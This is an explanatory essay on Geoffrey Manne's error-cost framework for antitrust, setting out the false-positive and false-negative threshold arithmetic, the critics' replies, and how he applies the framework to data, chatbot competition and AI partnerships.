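# Geoffrey Manne's error-cost argument against early antitrust action and regulation in AI markets

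## How the error-cost framework decides when to condemn conduct

Antitrust law prohibits agreements, mergers and monopoly practices that harm competition. The judges and agencies that apply it rarely know for certain how a business practice affects consumers, so they sometimes condemn or deter conduct that benefits consumers (a false positive, or Type I error) and sometimes allow conduct that harms competition (a false negative, or Type II error). The error-cost framework is a method for choosing legal rules that minimize the total expected cost of both errors and of running the legal system. Geoffrey Manne, an antitrust lawyer, applies the framework to AI markets and concludes that authorities should hold back from early antitrust action and regulation. His conclusion also depends on the premise that false positives usually cost more than false negatives, and on a set of claims about how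 AI markets work.

Manne founded the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a nonprofit research centre, in 2009 and has been its president since 2018. The centre's biography, *Geoffrey A. Manne*, lists earlier work as a law professor, in Microsoft's legal department, and as a research assistant to Richard Posner, the judge who co-wrote the 1974 article from which the framework derives.

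Critics question ICLE's funding. ICLE's *About Us* page says the centre is privately funded, takes no government grants or contract research, and has "industry partners" among its supporters. ICLE does not disclose its donors, but InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, found some in tax filings. The Charles Koch Institute gave $592,000 in 2021, and in 2022 the Sarah Scaife Foundation gave $125,000 and the Computer and Communications Industry Association gave $100,000. Amazon, Facebook and Google were dues-paying members of that association when Gizmodo published *Here's Who Funds the Tech Think Tanks*. The Tech Transparency Project's *From the Data* also lists an antitrust paper by Manne and Joshua Wright among the work of Google-funded academics. That listing is weaker evidence, because the project later removed another scholar's papers from its database, according to its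 *Google Academics Inc. Update*. Google replied in *Responding to the "Campaign for Accountability" report on academic research* that it requires grantees to disclose its support and does not try to shape their later work.

### Why the same conduct can help or harm

Price fixing is an easy antitrust case when the rivals combine nothing else in their businesses, because it reduces output and gives consumers nothing in return. Many cases that reach court are harder. A manufacturer that gives each dealer an exclusive territory ends competition among its own dealers, which may raise the price. But the dealers also have a reason to spend money on service and advertising, and the brand may compete better against other brands.

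Price cuts are even harder to judge, for the same reason. A firm that sells below cost may be competing for customers, or it may be practising predatory pricing, which means driving rivals out so that it can charge more later. A court can't tell which from the low price alone.

Easterbrook (1984), in *The Limits of Antitrust*, took another example from the music business. Two societies, ASCAP and BMI, sold licences that covered the work of nearly every composer at a single price. This could be seen as price fixing by almost an entire industry, or as a way to spare broadcasters thousands of separate negotiations. Easterbrook, then a law professor at Chicago and later a federal judge, thought the way litigation works led courts to handle such cases badly. A successful new practice injures competitors at once, and they sue, but economists may need years to work out why the practice succeeded.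 Until then, the defendant often has no good explanation to offer, and a judge who hears none is tempted to forbid the practice.

### The three costs

Easterbrook wanted a legal system that minimises total costs rather than one that demands certainty. He counted three costs: the harm from anticompetitive practices that escape condemnation, the loss from competitive practices that courts condemn or deter, and the expense of the system itself. "We do not hold three-week trials about parking tickets," he wrote, and the expense of the system is likewise a reason for the law to leave some harmful conduct alone.

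The idea was ten years old by then. In *Error Costs in Digital Markets* (2020), Manne traces it to a 1974 article on legal rulemaking by Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner, which set out a "social loss function" with much the same components. Ehrlich and Posner asked how precise the law should be. A precise rule costs little to apply, but it always prohibits some harmless acts and allows some harmful ones, and it goes out of date as technology changes. A general standard can be adapted to the facts of each case, but it leads to more litigation and weaker deterrence.

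Horowitz (1977), in *Decision Theory and Antitrust*, applied this kind of reasoning to antitrust enforcement, and in 1979 Paul Joskow and Alvin Klevorick used it to design a test for predatory pricing. They looked for the policy with the lowest sum of expected error costs and implementation costs, and concluded that no single rule would be best for every market. According to Salop (2017), in *An Enquiry Meet for the Case*, they advised starting with recoupment, which means asking whether the firm could later charge enough to recover its losses. The answer would settle most cases without a laborious comparison of prices with costs.

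Easterbrook said in a footnote that he had borrowed this approach and extended it to all of antitrust. Baker's *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis* (2015) credits Joskow and Klevorick with the method and objects to calling it distinctively Chicagoan. Manne answers that they dealt with one type of case, and mainly with the difficulty of predicting the future, whereas Easterbrook dealt with the ambiguity of business conduct in general. Priest's *The Limits Of Antitrust And The Chicago School Tradition* (2010) traces Easterbrook's article to Aaron Director and Ronald Coase, who expected judges to err and trusted markets over governments to correct monopoly. Baker and Priest can both be right, since the method and Easterbrook's expectations about courts and markets have different origins. Manne and Wright's *Innovation and the Limits of Antitrust* (2010) applied the method and those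 expectations together to markets in which firms compete by innovating.

### The threshold for condemning

The framework reduces to a short piece of arithmetic. Let p be the probability that a practice is harmful, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. A court that condemns the practice errs only if the practice was beneficial, so the expected cost of condemning is (1 − p) × C_FP. A court that allows it errs only if it was harmful, at an expected cost of p × C_FN. Condemning is therefore the cheaper choice when

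p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold for condemning conduct depends only on the ratio of the two costs. In a hypothetical case where each mistake costs $10 million, the threshold is 10/20, or 50%, so the court should condemn conduct that is more likely than not to be harmful. If a false positive costs $30 million and a false negative still costs $10 million, the threshold rises to 30/40, or 75%. With the same evidence, a judge who is 60% sure that a practice harms consumers should condemn it in the first case and allow it in the second.

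The threshold can also fall below one half. Salop imagines conduct that adds $10 million to consumers' wealth if it is beneficial and takes away $20 million if it is harmful, with a 40% chance of harm. The threshold here is one third, so the court should stop the conduct even though it is probably beneficial. Allowing it would cost consumers $2 million on average.

The costs in the formula extend well beyond the parties to the case, because a judgment sets a precedent that firms in other industries adjust to. Some may abandon useful practices after a wrongful condemnation, and others may copy a harmful practice that a court has let pass. Manne thinks these long-run effects are probably the largest cost of error. Salop includes them too, but points out that they are hard to estimate because one would have to know how much good and bad conduct a rule change would bring about, and what each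 was worth.

### Evidence and its price

A court's estimate of the probability p starts as a presumption about the whole category of conduct and changes as evidence comes in. In Salop's formulation, the odds that the conduct is harmful, given the evidence, equal the starting odds multiplied by how much more probable that evidence is if the conduct is harmful than if it is beneficial. Suppose a type of conduct is twice as likely to harm as to help, and both errors cost the same. To avoid condemnation, the defendant then needs evidence that is at least twice as probable if the conduct is beneficial as if it is harmful.

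Beliefs about how often a practice is harmful can matter more than the outcome of a trial. Easterbrook supposed that 5% of tying arrangements, in which a seller supplies one product only to buyers who take another, are harmful, and that courts err 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 arrangements, courts would correctly condemn 45 of the 50 harmful ones and wrongly condemn 95 of the 950 good ones. A verdict against the defendant would therefore raise the probability of harm from 5% to only about 32%. That is below a 50% threshold, and it justifies condemnation only if a false negative costs more than about twice as much as a false positive.

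The 5% figure and the idea that courts see a random sample are both assumptions, though. If plaintiffs chose their targets well enough that 30% of the arrangements in court were harmful (also an invented figure), a court with the same error rates would be right in about 79% of its condemnations. Wright and Mungan (2021), in *The Easterbrook Theorem*, doubt that plaintiffs are so discerning, because private plaintiffs collect triple damages if they win, which gives them reason to bring weak claims too.

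More evidence would reduce mistakes, but gathering it takes money and time. In a 1999 article that Manne draws on, C. Frederick Beckner and Salop treat this as a trade-off between the cost of errors and the cost of information, in which a court should keep investigating only while the expected saving from fewer errors exceeds the expense. The order of investigation also matters. In one of Salop's examples, a court knows that the benefits of some conduct lie between $90 million and $110 million and the harms between $50 million and $150 million. The court should investigate the harms first, because a precise figure for harm may well settle the case, whereas any precise figure for benefit would still fall within the range of possible harms.

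### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The formula works only if someone can put numbers into it, and Manne admits that courts usually cannot. He draws on the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk and uncertainty. Under risk, the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as at a roulette table, and can calculate. Under uncertainty, the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, and must use judgment. Manne adds a worse condition, ignorance, in which the decision-maker knows neither. He believes that judges decide most antitrust cases in ignorance, especially when a business practice is new.

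Herbert Hovenkamp and Fiona Scott Morton are more hopeful. They argue that economic theory since the 1980s, especially game theory, has made many more anticompetitive patterns understandable. Manne replies that much of this work proves only that harm is possible under certain conditions, and that more competing models may leave a generalist judge more confused. His reply has some force against theory alone, but less against theory that economists have tested on data from the industry in question.

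Lack of knowledge is also a problem for Manne's argument. If the size of the harms and benefits is "essentially never knowable", as he writes, then the facts of a case can't establish the ratio of error costs. That ratio has to come from general theory or the record of past cases, and it will largely decide the outcome where the evidence is thin.

### How courts build the framework into law

Judges sort cases with simplified rules, which Easterbrook called filters, rather than by calculating thresholds. The filters apply before anyone attempts a full weighing of effects. Easterbrook had little faith in that weighing. He predicted that twelve economists with all the data and an unlimited computer budget would still disagree about whether a practice helped consumers.

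The broadest filter is the choice between a per se rule and the rule of reason. A per se rule condemns a type of conduct without examining its effects in the particular case. Under the rule of reason, the court examines whether the conduct harms competition on balance. The Supreme Court reserves per se treatment for restraints that courts know well and can confidently expect to fail the rule of reason in almost every case. In the formula, p is then so high that a trial would prevent few false positives, and skipping it saves money. The per se category shrank as economists found benefits in practices that courts had condemned outright. In *Leegin* (2007), the Court removed minimum resale prices from the category, 96 years after it put them there.

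Easterbrook proposed five more filters. A plaintiff would have to show that the defendant has market power, meaning the ability to raise prices profitably, and that the practice could enrich the defendant by harming consumers. The court would then ask whether firms in the industry use different methods of production and distribution, whether the evidence is consistent with a fall in output, and who is suing. He thought a suit by a business rival often signals that the practice is good for consumers. Salop objects that a rival may complain because the defendant has raised the rival's costs, which can also hurt consumers.

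Procedural rules can also guard against mistaken condemnation. In *Matsushita* (1986), American television makers accused 21 Japanese manufacturers of conspiring to sell below cost in the United States. The Supreme Court thought such schemes implausible and demanded stronger evidence before a case could go to trial, because mistaken inferences would "chill the very conduct the antitrust laws are designed to protect." The decision rests on a belief that predation is rare. *Predatory Pricing*, a paper on strategic theory and legal policy, argues that this belief has uncertain foundations and is in tension with modern economics.

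*Twombly* (2007) lets courts screen out weak cases earlier, at the complaint stage. Plaintiffs must allege facts that make an unlawful agreement plausible before they can begin discovery, the exchange of documents and testimony before trial. Discovery accounts for most of the expense of an antitrust suit, and the Court feared that defendants would settle even weak cases to avoid it. *Trinko* (2004) concerned the substance of the law. The plaintiff alleged that Verizon had given rival telephone companies poor access to its network. The Court weighed the slight benefit of antitrust intervention in an already regulated industry against the cost of false positives, and declined to expand a monopolist's duty to deal with competitors.

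Manne also lists market definition. A plaintiff who must identify the product, its substitutes and the limits on the defendant's pricing narrows the dispute and teaches the court how an unfamiliar business works. Easterbrook, however, called the search for the "right" market a fool's errand in most cases and preferred direct evidence of power over price.

Burdens of proof come closest to the formula. American civil courts ordinarily ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. This 50% threshold is optimal only if the two errors cost the same, and Wright and Mungan show that the standard should be stricter if false positives cost more. Salop would vary the burden according to what economists know about each narrow category of conduct. The law already does some of this. It presumes that mergers between significant competitors in highly concentrated markets are harmful unless the merging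 firms rebut the presumption, while it protects price cuts that stay above cost from predation claims.

### A rule that takes no side

The threshold formula does not itself favour defendants. Beckner and Salop use the same method as Manne. Because effects on deterrence are so hard to measure, Salop suggests that courts start by assuming equal error costs and depart from that assumption where they have a specific reason to. Baker calls decision theory a neutral economic tool and argues that mistaken assumptions tilt it against intervention.

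Manne's own side separates minimising total costs from the preference for excusing doubtful conduct. ICLE's summary, *'The Limits of Antitrust' by Frank Easterbrook*, treats them as two distinct insights, and Manne describes the greater cost of false positives as "a further premise" that is not uncontroversial. Easterbrook defended that premise mainly on the ground that competition erodes monopoly, while nothing comparable corrects a bad precedent. This premise leads the framework to favour restraint. Under Salop's default, a judge who is 60% sure that a practice is harmful condemns it. The judge excuses it only after accepting that a false positive costs at least one and a half times as much as a false negative.

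## Why Manne thinks false positives cost more, and why critics disagree

Manne adopts Easterbrook's three reasons for excusing doubtful conduct, which concern how often business practices do harm, how large the losses are and how long mistakes last. He also adds some of his own.

### Easterbrook's three reasons

Easterbrook thought that most forms of cooperation between firms are beneficial, so a court that excuses a practice it doesn't understand will usually do no harm. He knew economists could prove that a normally useful practice might be harmful under certain conditions. But searching for those rare cases costs a lot, and the search itself deters useful conduct.

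The claim that most conduct is beneficial is about frequency, so in the threshold formula it belongs in the probability of harm, not the ratio of error costs. It gives a judge good reason to start with a low probability of harm. A judge who also raises the threshold because most conduct is beneficial counts the same fact twice.

Easterbrook's next reason does bear on cost. He argued that competition erodes monopoly, while bad precedents last. By this reasoning, the loss from a wrongly excused practice shrinks over time because high prices attract new firms, though he admitted that this correction "may be a long time coming."

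He also thought that lost efficiency is usually a bigger loss than monopoly pricing, because a more efficient practice saves money on every unit a firm makes. Suppose a firm sells 100 units. A practice that cuts its costs by $1 a unit saves $100. If a different practice lets the firm charge $1 more than the competitive price, and buyers therefore buy 10 fewer units, the economy loses only what those 10 units were worth to buyers above their cost of production, or about $5. In this example, banning the useful practice costs the economy twenty times as much as allowing the harmful one.

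The gap is so wide partly because the example leaves out the extra $90 that buyers pay for the other 90 units. That money goes to the firm's owners, so consumers lose it but the economy as a whole doesn't. Manne describes the task of antitrust as maximising consumer welfare. By that measure, the harmful practice costs consumers about $95, and the $100 saving counts only to the extent that the firm passes it on in lower prices.

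The example also assumes the market was competitive to begin with. Carlton (2023) analyses how the harm from an antitrust error changes when price already exceeds the cost of making one more unit, for instance because firms have market power. If the price in the example had started $5 above that cost, losing 10 units would cost the economy about $55 instead of $5. Existing market power also increases the harm from banning a practice that would have increased output, so it doesn't automatically favour intervention.

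### Mistakes that leave no trace

Manne also argues that people are more likely to notice and correct a mistake when a court excuses a harmful practice than when the law deters a useful one. The excused practice goes on hurting competitors, customers or suppliers, and they complain. Another agency, a private plaintiff or a foreign authority may then take up the case, and an agency can sometimes undo a harmful merger years later. When a firm drops a useful practice for fear of liability, customers don't know what they missed, and the firm can't sue the government for deterring it. A court can correct the rule only if a firm breaks it and is taken to court.

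Manne concludes that the most mistaken strict rules may also be the least likely to be corrected. If the law clearly banned all mergers above a certain size, firms would obey, and courts would rarely consider whether the ban made sense. A rule that is only slightly too strict will produce more test cases, but overturning it does less good. He limits this claim to rules within a plausible range, since a ban on all contracts, for example, would not survive.

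Manne's main example of a lasting error is the ban on minimum resale price maintenance, in which a manufacturer sets the lowest price its retailers may charge. The Supreme Court imposed the ban in *Dr. Miles* (1911). Economists later recognised that the practice, like exclusive territories, can encourage service and promotion. One economist criticised the reasoning behind the ban in 1916, and Lester Telser won over most of the profession in 1960. The Court took almost another 50 years to overturn the ban, in *Leegin* (2007).

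Baker points out that the ban was much weaker in practice than its long life suggests. From 1919 the Court let a manufacturer announce its prices in advance and stop supplying retailers who discounted. Between 1952 and 1975 Congress let states permit the agreements in certain industries, and in the 1980s the Court raised the burden of proof for plaintiffs. Baker also considers the merits of the ban unsettled. As a reason for continued concern about the practice, he cites a study by MacKay and Smith that compared states with different rules on it. Joshua Wright, Manne's co-author, questions how much that study proves.

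*Dr. Miles* is good evidence that a precedent can survive for decades after the economics behind it has been discredited. It is weaker evidence for Manne's idea about untested rules, because firms kept litigating over the rule and the Court kept narrowing it. The 1919 workaround also illustrates a point Baker takes from Alan Devlin and Michael Jacobs, that a firm that can't use the best practice will use the next best. The cost of a false positive is therefore only the difference between the two, which may be small.

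### How long each error lasts

Baker disputes the claim about correction because he thinks entry by new firms is often too slow or too rare to make up for false negatives. Supporters of the claim cite dominant firms that eventually lost their position, such as General Motors, IBM, Kodak and Xerox, but he notes that these firms generally stayed dominant for decades. High prices also don't always attract rivals, because a newcomer cares about the price after it enters and may expect its own entry to push that price down.

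He also cites a study of 81 international cartels by Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow. The cartels lasted more than eight years on average, even though antitrust enforcement ended about 80% of them. Without enforcement, many would presumably have lasted longer. The figure is weaker evidence about the conduct Manne wants to protect, since nearly everyone agrees that courts should condemn price-fixing cartels.

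Baker discusses how quickly courts correct legal errors, citing two Supreme Court precedents that lasted seven and ten years. The first, *Appalachian Coals* (1933), wrongly allowed coal producers to sell through a joint agency. Only the second, *Schwinn*, was too strict. It ruled against restrictions on dealers in 1967, and the Court overruled it in 1977. Baker also mentions the Court's strict merger decisions of the 1960s, which the Court has never revisited, though lower courts have moved away from them.

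*Appalachian Coals* does show a gap in Easterbrook's comparison, because a wrongful acquittal can also create a lasting precedent. In pay-for-delay deals, the maker of a brand-name drug pays a generic rival to drop its patent challenge and stay off the market for a time. Lower courts largely shielded these deals until the Supreme Court intervened in 2013. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) estimated that they cost consumers about $3.5 billion a year. Market entry was a poor remedy because the deals were designed to delay it.

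Manne calls Baker's remarks about slow entry "largely unobjectionable." He says the argument never required markets to correct themselves quickly, only more readily than courts do. He thinks it virtually certain that anticompetitive conduct will eventually stop mattering, whereas a legal error may never be corrected. But eventual correction isn't enough to show which error costs more, because that depends on how long the correction takes.

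Suppose, with invented figures, that a false negative costs $10 million a year for 5 years and a false positive costs $4 million a year for 20 years. Without discounting, the totals are $50 million and $80 million, so a court should condemn conduct only if the probability of harm is above 80/130, or about 62%. If the durations are swapped, the totals are $200 million and $20 million, and the threshold falls to 20/220, or about 9%. At these annual costs, a false positive costs more in total only if it lasts more than two and a half times as long as a false negative.

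The threshold varies just as much across the historical examples. With the same annual costs, it is 33% if we combine Baker's eight-year cartel with the ten-year life of *Schwinn*, and 83% if we use the 96 years of *Dr. Miles* instead. Discounting future losses at 5% a year lowers the 83% to about 55%, because losses many decades away then add little to the total. Nobody has a representative sample of either kind of error, so each side can choose the durations that suit it.

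### Rising markups and profits

In *Framing the Chicago School of Antitrust Analysis*, Hovenkamp and Scott Morton (2019) would reverse the premise. They think markets tend naturally towards market power, so false negatives should be the law's greater concern. As evidence, they cite a steady rise in markups (the gap between price and cost) since the 1980s and growth in profits from 2% to 14% of the American economy over three decades. They blame weaker antitrust enforcement.

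Manne disputes both the numbers and the explanation. He cites research that found a much smaller rise in markups, and another study that found profits had risen but stayed within their historical range. He also cites Sharat Ganapati, who studied American industries outside manufacturing from 1972 to 2012 and found that growing concentration went along with higher productivity. Another group of economists found that from 1990 to 2014 concentration rose nationally but fell locally, as large firms expanded into new towns. In a paper she co-wrote, Scott Morton herself advises giving little weight to statistical links between concentration and prices.

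These replies are strongest against the idea that concentration by itself proves harm. They are weaker against the figures on markups and profits that Hovenkamp and Scott Morton rely on, which economists measure separately from concentration. But even a large rise in markups would not show which legal error costs more. That also depends on how much of the rise stricter enforcement would have prevented and how much useful conduct it would have deterred. The paper Scott Morton co-wrote says weaker enforcement "may be a contributor" and calls for more research.

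Herbert Hovenkamp goes further in *Antitrust Error Costs* (2022), calling the premise an anti-enforcement bias. He traces it to the 1940s and 1950s, when George Stigler and Milton Friedman tried to replace theories of imperfect competition with models in which competition nearly always prevails. He says economists were already abandoning those models when Easterbrook wrote, because models of imperfect competition were easier to test and more useful for policy. He believes that merger policy went wrong in the mid-1980s and that the framework survives mainly because firms profit from weak enforcement.

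Manne had already rejected a similar history from Hovenkamp and Scott Morton as a caricature. He replies that Chicago economists such as Ronald Coase and Telser explained unusual contracts as responses to market failures, so they could hardly have assumed that markets were perfect. As early as 1956, Aaron Director and Edward Levi described how a monopolist could gain by raising its rivals' costs. This is a fair answer about the history of ideas, but it doesn't show that entry usually corrects monopoly, and Hovenkamp's point about who profits doesn't disprove that premise.

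Manne also says that evidence against the premise is as hard to find as evidence for it, and that this lack of knowledge is a reason to accept the premise. Wright and Mungan, who support the premise, concede that it is very difficult to test. Manne's inference is hard to follow, because if nobody knows which error costs more, Salop's default of equal costs is the more natural starting point.

### Incumbents who don't wait for entry

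In *Startup Acquisitions, Error Costs, and Antitrust Policy* (2020), Kevin Bryan and Erik Hovenkamp argue that Easterbrook wrongly treats the incumbent as passive when he expects its profits to attract an entrant that brings prices down. The incumbent stands to lose those profits, so it has a reason to prevent this, and one way is to buy the entrant. Bryan and Hovenkamp conclude that the error-cost argument carries little weight for startup acquisitions by dominant firms, and they favour a limited increase in intervention.

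In *Technology Mergers and the Market for Corporate Control* (2022), Manne and colleagues call tougher merger rules premature. They accept that there is some evidence of "killer acquisitions" among drug companies, in which a firm buys a rival's project to shut it down, but say there is none in the technology sector. A successful incumbent may be the company best able to run the startup. Investors also fund young firms partly in the hope of selling them, and the paper cites research in which barriers to mergers reduced early investment. In their view, nobody has found a reliable way to identify harmful deals in advance.

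This is a serious argument about whether agencies could enforce a tougher rule well, but it doesn't show that the market corrects itself. If an incumbent can buy each promising rival, high prices may attract startups for years without ever falling. A defender of restraint then has to rely on the benefits of acquisitions and the difficulty of telling harmful ones from harmless ones, because entry may not limit the damage from a mistaken approval.

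### What studies and case counts can show

The best evidence against early intervention concerns vertical restraints, the conditions that firms impose on their suppliers or distributors. Manne cites several literature reviews that found mostly beneficial or neutral effects. One study of petrol stations helps explain why. A refiner that owns stations has a reason to charge competing stations more, but it also avoids adding a second markup at its own stations. Each effect was worth about one or two cents a gallon, and they cancelled out.

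Baker's counterexamples include a study that Wright co-wrote on exclusive dealing in the beer trade, which found lower beer sales where state law allowed the practice. Of two other studies of exclusive dealing in beer, one found no increase in rivals' distribution costs and the other found that exclusive distributors sold more. Baker also lists studies that found predatory pricing in sugar, shipping, telephones and other industries, often in periods when enforcement was weak. So the evidence supports a low starting probability of harm for many vertical restraints, but not for all conduct.

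For mergers, Manne relies on a 2018 review by Michael Vita and David Osinski of the FTC. They re-examined seven mergers from the 2000s that the economist John Kwoka had used as evidence of lax merger enforcement. Prices had not risen after four, the results for one were disputed, and one was a completed merger that the government had successfully challenged. Only Whirlpool's purchase of Maytag suggested a failure to act. This undermines Kwoka's evidence for that decade, but seven mergers are too few to estimate how often agencies approve harmful deals.

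Manne argues that merger retrospectives, which compare prices before and after a deal, can reveal only false negatives, because a merger that an agency blocked, or that firms never dared to propose, produces no later prices to study. He is right that the studies can't give direct evidence of false positives, but they can give indirect evidence. If the deals that agencies only just approved nearly always turned out harmless, the agencies were probably blocking some harmless ones too. The studies also measure how often approved mergers raise prices, which is half of what the framework needs.

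Critics of weak enforcement often cite Michael Carrier's count of 222 rule-of-reason cases that reached a final decision from 1999 to 2009. In 215 of them, or 97%, the plaintiff lost for failing to prove an anticompetitive effect. (Manne calls these Section 2 cases, meaning monopolisation cases, but Carrier's count covers the rule of reason generally.) Manne replies that most of the plaintiffs were private parties hoping for triple damages. Courts may have been rejecting many weak claims while the law deterred harmful conduct, or they may have been allowing harmful conduct. We can't tell which from the count, because it doesn't show how many of the 222 defendants had harmed competition.

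It does show, though, that at most seven of those 222 cases could have ended in a wrongful condemnation. If false positives under the rule of reason do much harm, most of it must come from settlements and from useful practices that firms never tried. Manne says these losses leave no trace, which explains why the evidence is missing but is not a substitute for it.

Wright and Mungan count at least fourteen Supreme Court justices who have voted for decisions that treat false positives as the worse error since Easterbrook wrote in 1984. Baker accepts that the older, stricter rules probably discouraged efficient conduct, but he points out that today's conservatives start from a law much friendlier to defendants. Courts that have already removed many false positives have fewer left to remove, which weakens the case for adding new protections for defendants more than the case for keeping existing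 ones.

### Why innovation might make false positives worse

Manne and Wright argued in *Innovation and the Limits of Antitrust* that innovation makes false positives both more likely and more costly. New products often come with unfamiliar business practices. Economists have tended to explain these practices as attempts at monopoly, and courts have been similarly hostile, until later research found benefits. Coase complained in 1972 that an economist who doesn't understand a business practice "looks for a monopoly explanation." Manne and Auer, in *Antitrust Dystopia and Antitrust Nostalgia*, call the tendency to judge new arrangements by older ones a "nostalgia bias." They think it is especially strong for new technologies, because people have not yet seen dominant firms in those markets lose their position.

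The extra harm from a wrongful condemnation is that it may discourage later innovation. An estimate of prices and output in the original market would not include that loss.

The claim that false positives are more likely has some historical support, but unfamiliarity can also lead a court to overlook a new way of excluding rivals. The claim about cost also applies to false negatives, because they too can suppress innovation. Baker's examples include a newspaper that tried to protect its monopoly from a radio station, and Visa and MasterCard rules that stopped banks from issuing rival cards with new features. He also cites Microsoft's exclusion of internet browsers and the Java programming language, which threatened the dominance of Windows.

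Manne and Auer read the Microsoft case differently, arguing that many of the feared harms never happened, for reasons unrelated to the lawsuit, and that critics had overestimated Microsoft's ability to hold back its competitors. Neither reading can be confirmed with certainty, because nobody can observe how Microsoft would have behaved without the case. But the newspaper and card examples don't depend on that dispute. Innovation makes a false positive more harmful when the challenged practice is itself the new idea, and a false negative more harmful when the practice keeps someone else's new idea out of the market.

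## What Manne claims about data, partnerships and market boundaries in AI

Manne's writing on AI applies these general claims to an industry with many new products and unfamiliar deals. He and Dirk Auer, ICLE's director of competition policy, made the core argument in February 2024 in ICLE's *From Data Myths to Data Reality*. Later that year they submitted three filings, all titled *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, to the European Commission in March (Manne and Auer, 2024), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in May (Manne, Auer and Zuniga, 2024), and the US Justice Department in July (Manne, Auer and colleagues, 2024).

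All four texts argue that large technology companies' data gives them little advantage in AI. The filings to the CMA and the Justice Department also defend AI partnerships, in which a large company invests in an AI developer, sells it cloud computing, licenses its models or hires its staff without buying the firm. The Justice Department filing adds that nobody yet knows where the markets for AI products begin and end.

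The CMA filing applies the asymmetry premise to AI: "the cost of false positives is particularly high in key industries like AI." Manne and colleagues support this with an argument about investment, quoting French president Emmanuel Macron's warning that Europe could end up regulating things it no longer invents. They suggest the UK could attract startups by assuring founders that they will nearly always be free to sell to a larger company.

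In an important industry, wrongly condemning conduct and wrongly allowing it both do more harm, because a monopoly over a technology that many businesses depend on would hurt all of them. If AI's importance doubles the harm from both errors, the threshold for condemning conduct doesn't change. Most of the evidence in the filings instead concerns how likely the incumbents' conduct in AI is to do harm at all.

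### The value of more data

Regulators worry about data network effects, in which more users yield more data, the data improves the product, and the better product draws more users, until no newcomer can catch up. Some also fear that data from one market can help a company take over another. The European Commission let Google buy Fitbit, which makes fitness trackers, only on condition that Google keep Fitbit's data out of its advertising business. The FTC cited Meta's data on headset users when it sued to stop Meta from buying Within, the maker of a virtual-reality fitness app. A 2019 review for the UK government, led by the economist Jason Furman, warned that existing large companies might be best placed to exploit AI because of their data.

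Manne and Auer answer that data has diminishing returns, so having the most data matters less than having enough. But a larger firm can keep its lead even when returns diminish. Suppose each doubling of a firm's data adds one point to the quality of its product. A firm with data from 1 million users gains a point by adding another million. A firm with data from 64 million has to add 64 million to gain a point, but it is already six points ahead. To show that data doesn't protect incumbents, Manne and Auer need the stronger claim that quality levels off at an amount of data newcomers can get.

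Manne and his co-authors cite the economist Catherine Tucker, who found little evidence of economies of scale in digital data where one would expect them. Their own 2021 survey of the research reached a similar conclusion. Both reviews predate ChatGPT, so they cover older digital services. On AI, ICLE cites research in which a small set of carefully chosen images improved an image generator more than indiscriminate data would, and other work in which computer-generated training images outperformed real ones. The article argues that the most useful data is often specific to the task. Uber had no customer data when it challenged taxi companies that did.

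GSM8K is a weak example for the article's claim that OpenAI and similar firms rely largely on public datasets. It contains only about 8,500 school mathematics problems, so its use is very little evidence of where developers get most of their training text.

Manne and Auer also object to the idea that data is a barrier to entry. They argue that companies use data to make products better or cheaper, so if data counted as a barrier, any improvement by an incumbent could count as one too, and antitrust law would discourage firms from competing. This is a good reply to anyone who objects to a company simply because it has learned from its users. It doesn't address the Justice Department's complaint about Google's search engine, which ICLE quotes, because the department alleged that Google's anticompetitive practices had denied rivals the scale they needed to learn.

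In the filings, Manne and Auer also warn that forcing companies to share data could reduce competition. They rely on a theoretical model by Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, in which sharing hurts consumers when two firms are evenly matched, because each then has less reason to compete hard for users. But in the same model, sharing helps consumers when one firm is far enough ahead, because it makes the other more competitive. Manne and Auer themselves describe OpenAI as having been far ahead in 2024, so the model supports their argument less than they suggest.

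### ChatGPT's lead and Google's recovery

Manne and Auer's main evidence was that the companies with the most data were losing. Google and Meta had worked on AI for about a decade, and Meta had perhaps the world's largest collection of real conversations, but OpenAI had the first big success. In April 2023 ChatGPT had 206.7 million unique visitors, against 19.5 million for Google's chatbot, Bard. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, more than four times faster than TikTok, the previous record holder. Manne and Auer concluded that engineering decisions had mattered more than data.

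ChatGPT's success refutes the strongest version of the data theory, in which nobody can enter without an incumbent's data. It couldn't show whether the lead would last. Manne and Auer acknowledged this, calling the market changeable and declining to predict whether the incumbents would catch up. There were already signs of change in May 2023, when Bard's traffic rose 187% and ChatGPT's growth flattened, according to the headline of the post by the web-traffic firm Similarweb that supplied the April figures.

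Google has since closed much of the gap with OpenAI. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users across its products in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). Google's Gemini app, Bard's successor, has passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (October 2026).

The two totals aren't directly comparable. Everyone who uses a product in a given week also counts as a user that month, so OpenAI's monthly total must be at least 1.2 billion and is probably higher. Market shares can also differ greatly from user totals. *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had about 75% of the US chatbot market in December 2025. Microsoft's Copilot had 9.4%, the startup Perplexity 7.4% and Gemini almost 6%, even though Google had reported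 650 million monthly users worldwide that autumn.

Manne can cite Google's recovery as evidence that OpenAI's early lead didn't lock rivals out, and that a large incumbent can put pressure on the leader. His critics can reply that an incumbent can start late with a weaker product and still reach a billion people, because it has money, computing power and existing services through which to offer its chatbot. User totals can't settle this because they don't show how many people chose Gemini because it was good and how many used it because Google had put it in front of them.

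### Partnerships and their reviews

The CMA asked for comments on three deals in 2024, and Manne and colleagues thought none of them needed a merger investigation. Amazon had reportedly invested $4 billion in Anthropic, which was worth $18.4 billion, suggesting a stake of roughly 22%. It reportedly got no board seat or special voting rights. Microsoft had put $16 million into the French developer Mistral AI, less than 1% of Mistral's $2.1 billion value. Microsoft had also hired two of Inflection AI's three founders and paid $620 million for a non-exclusive licence to sell access to Inflection's model.

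Manne and colleagues infer in the filings that none of the deals gave the larger company control. They describe all three as purchases of minority stakes, but that doesn't fit the Inflection deal, in which Microsoft hired staff and obtained a licence. They concede that the licence might give Microsoft some limited control over Inflection's strategy, though they saw no evidence of it.

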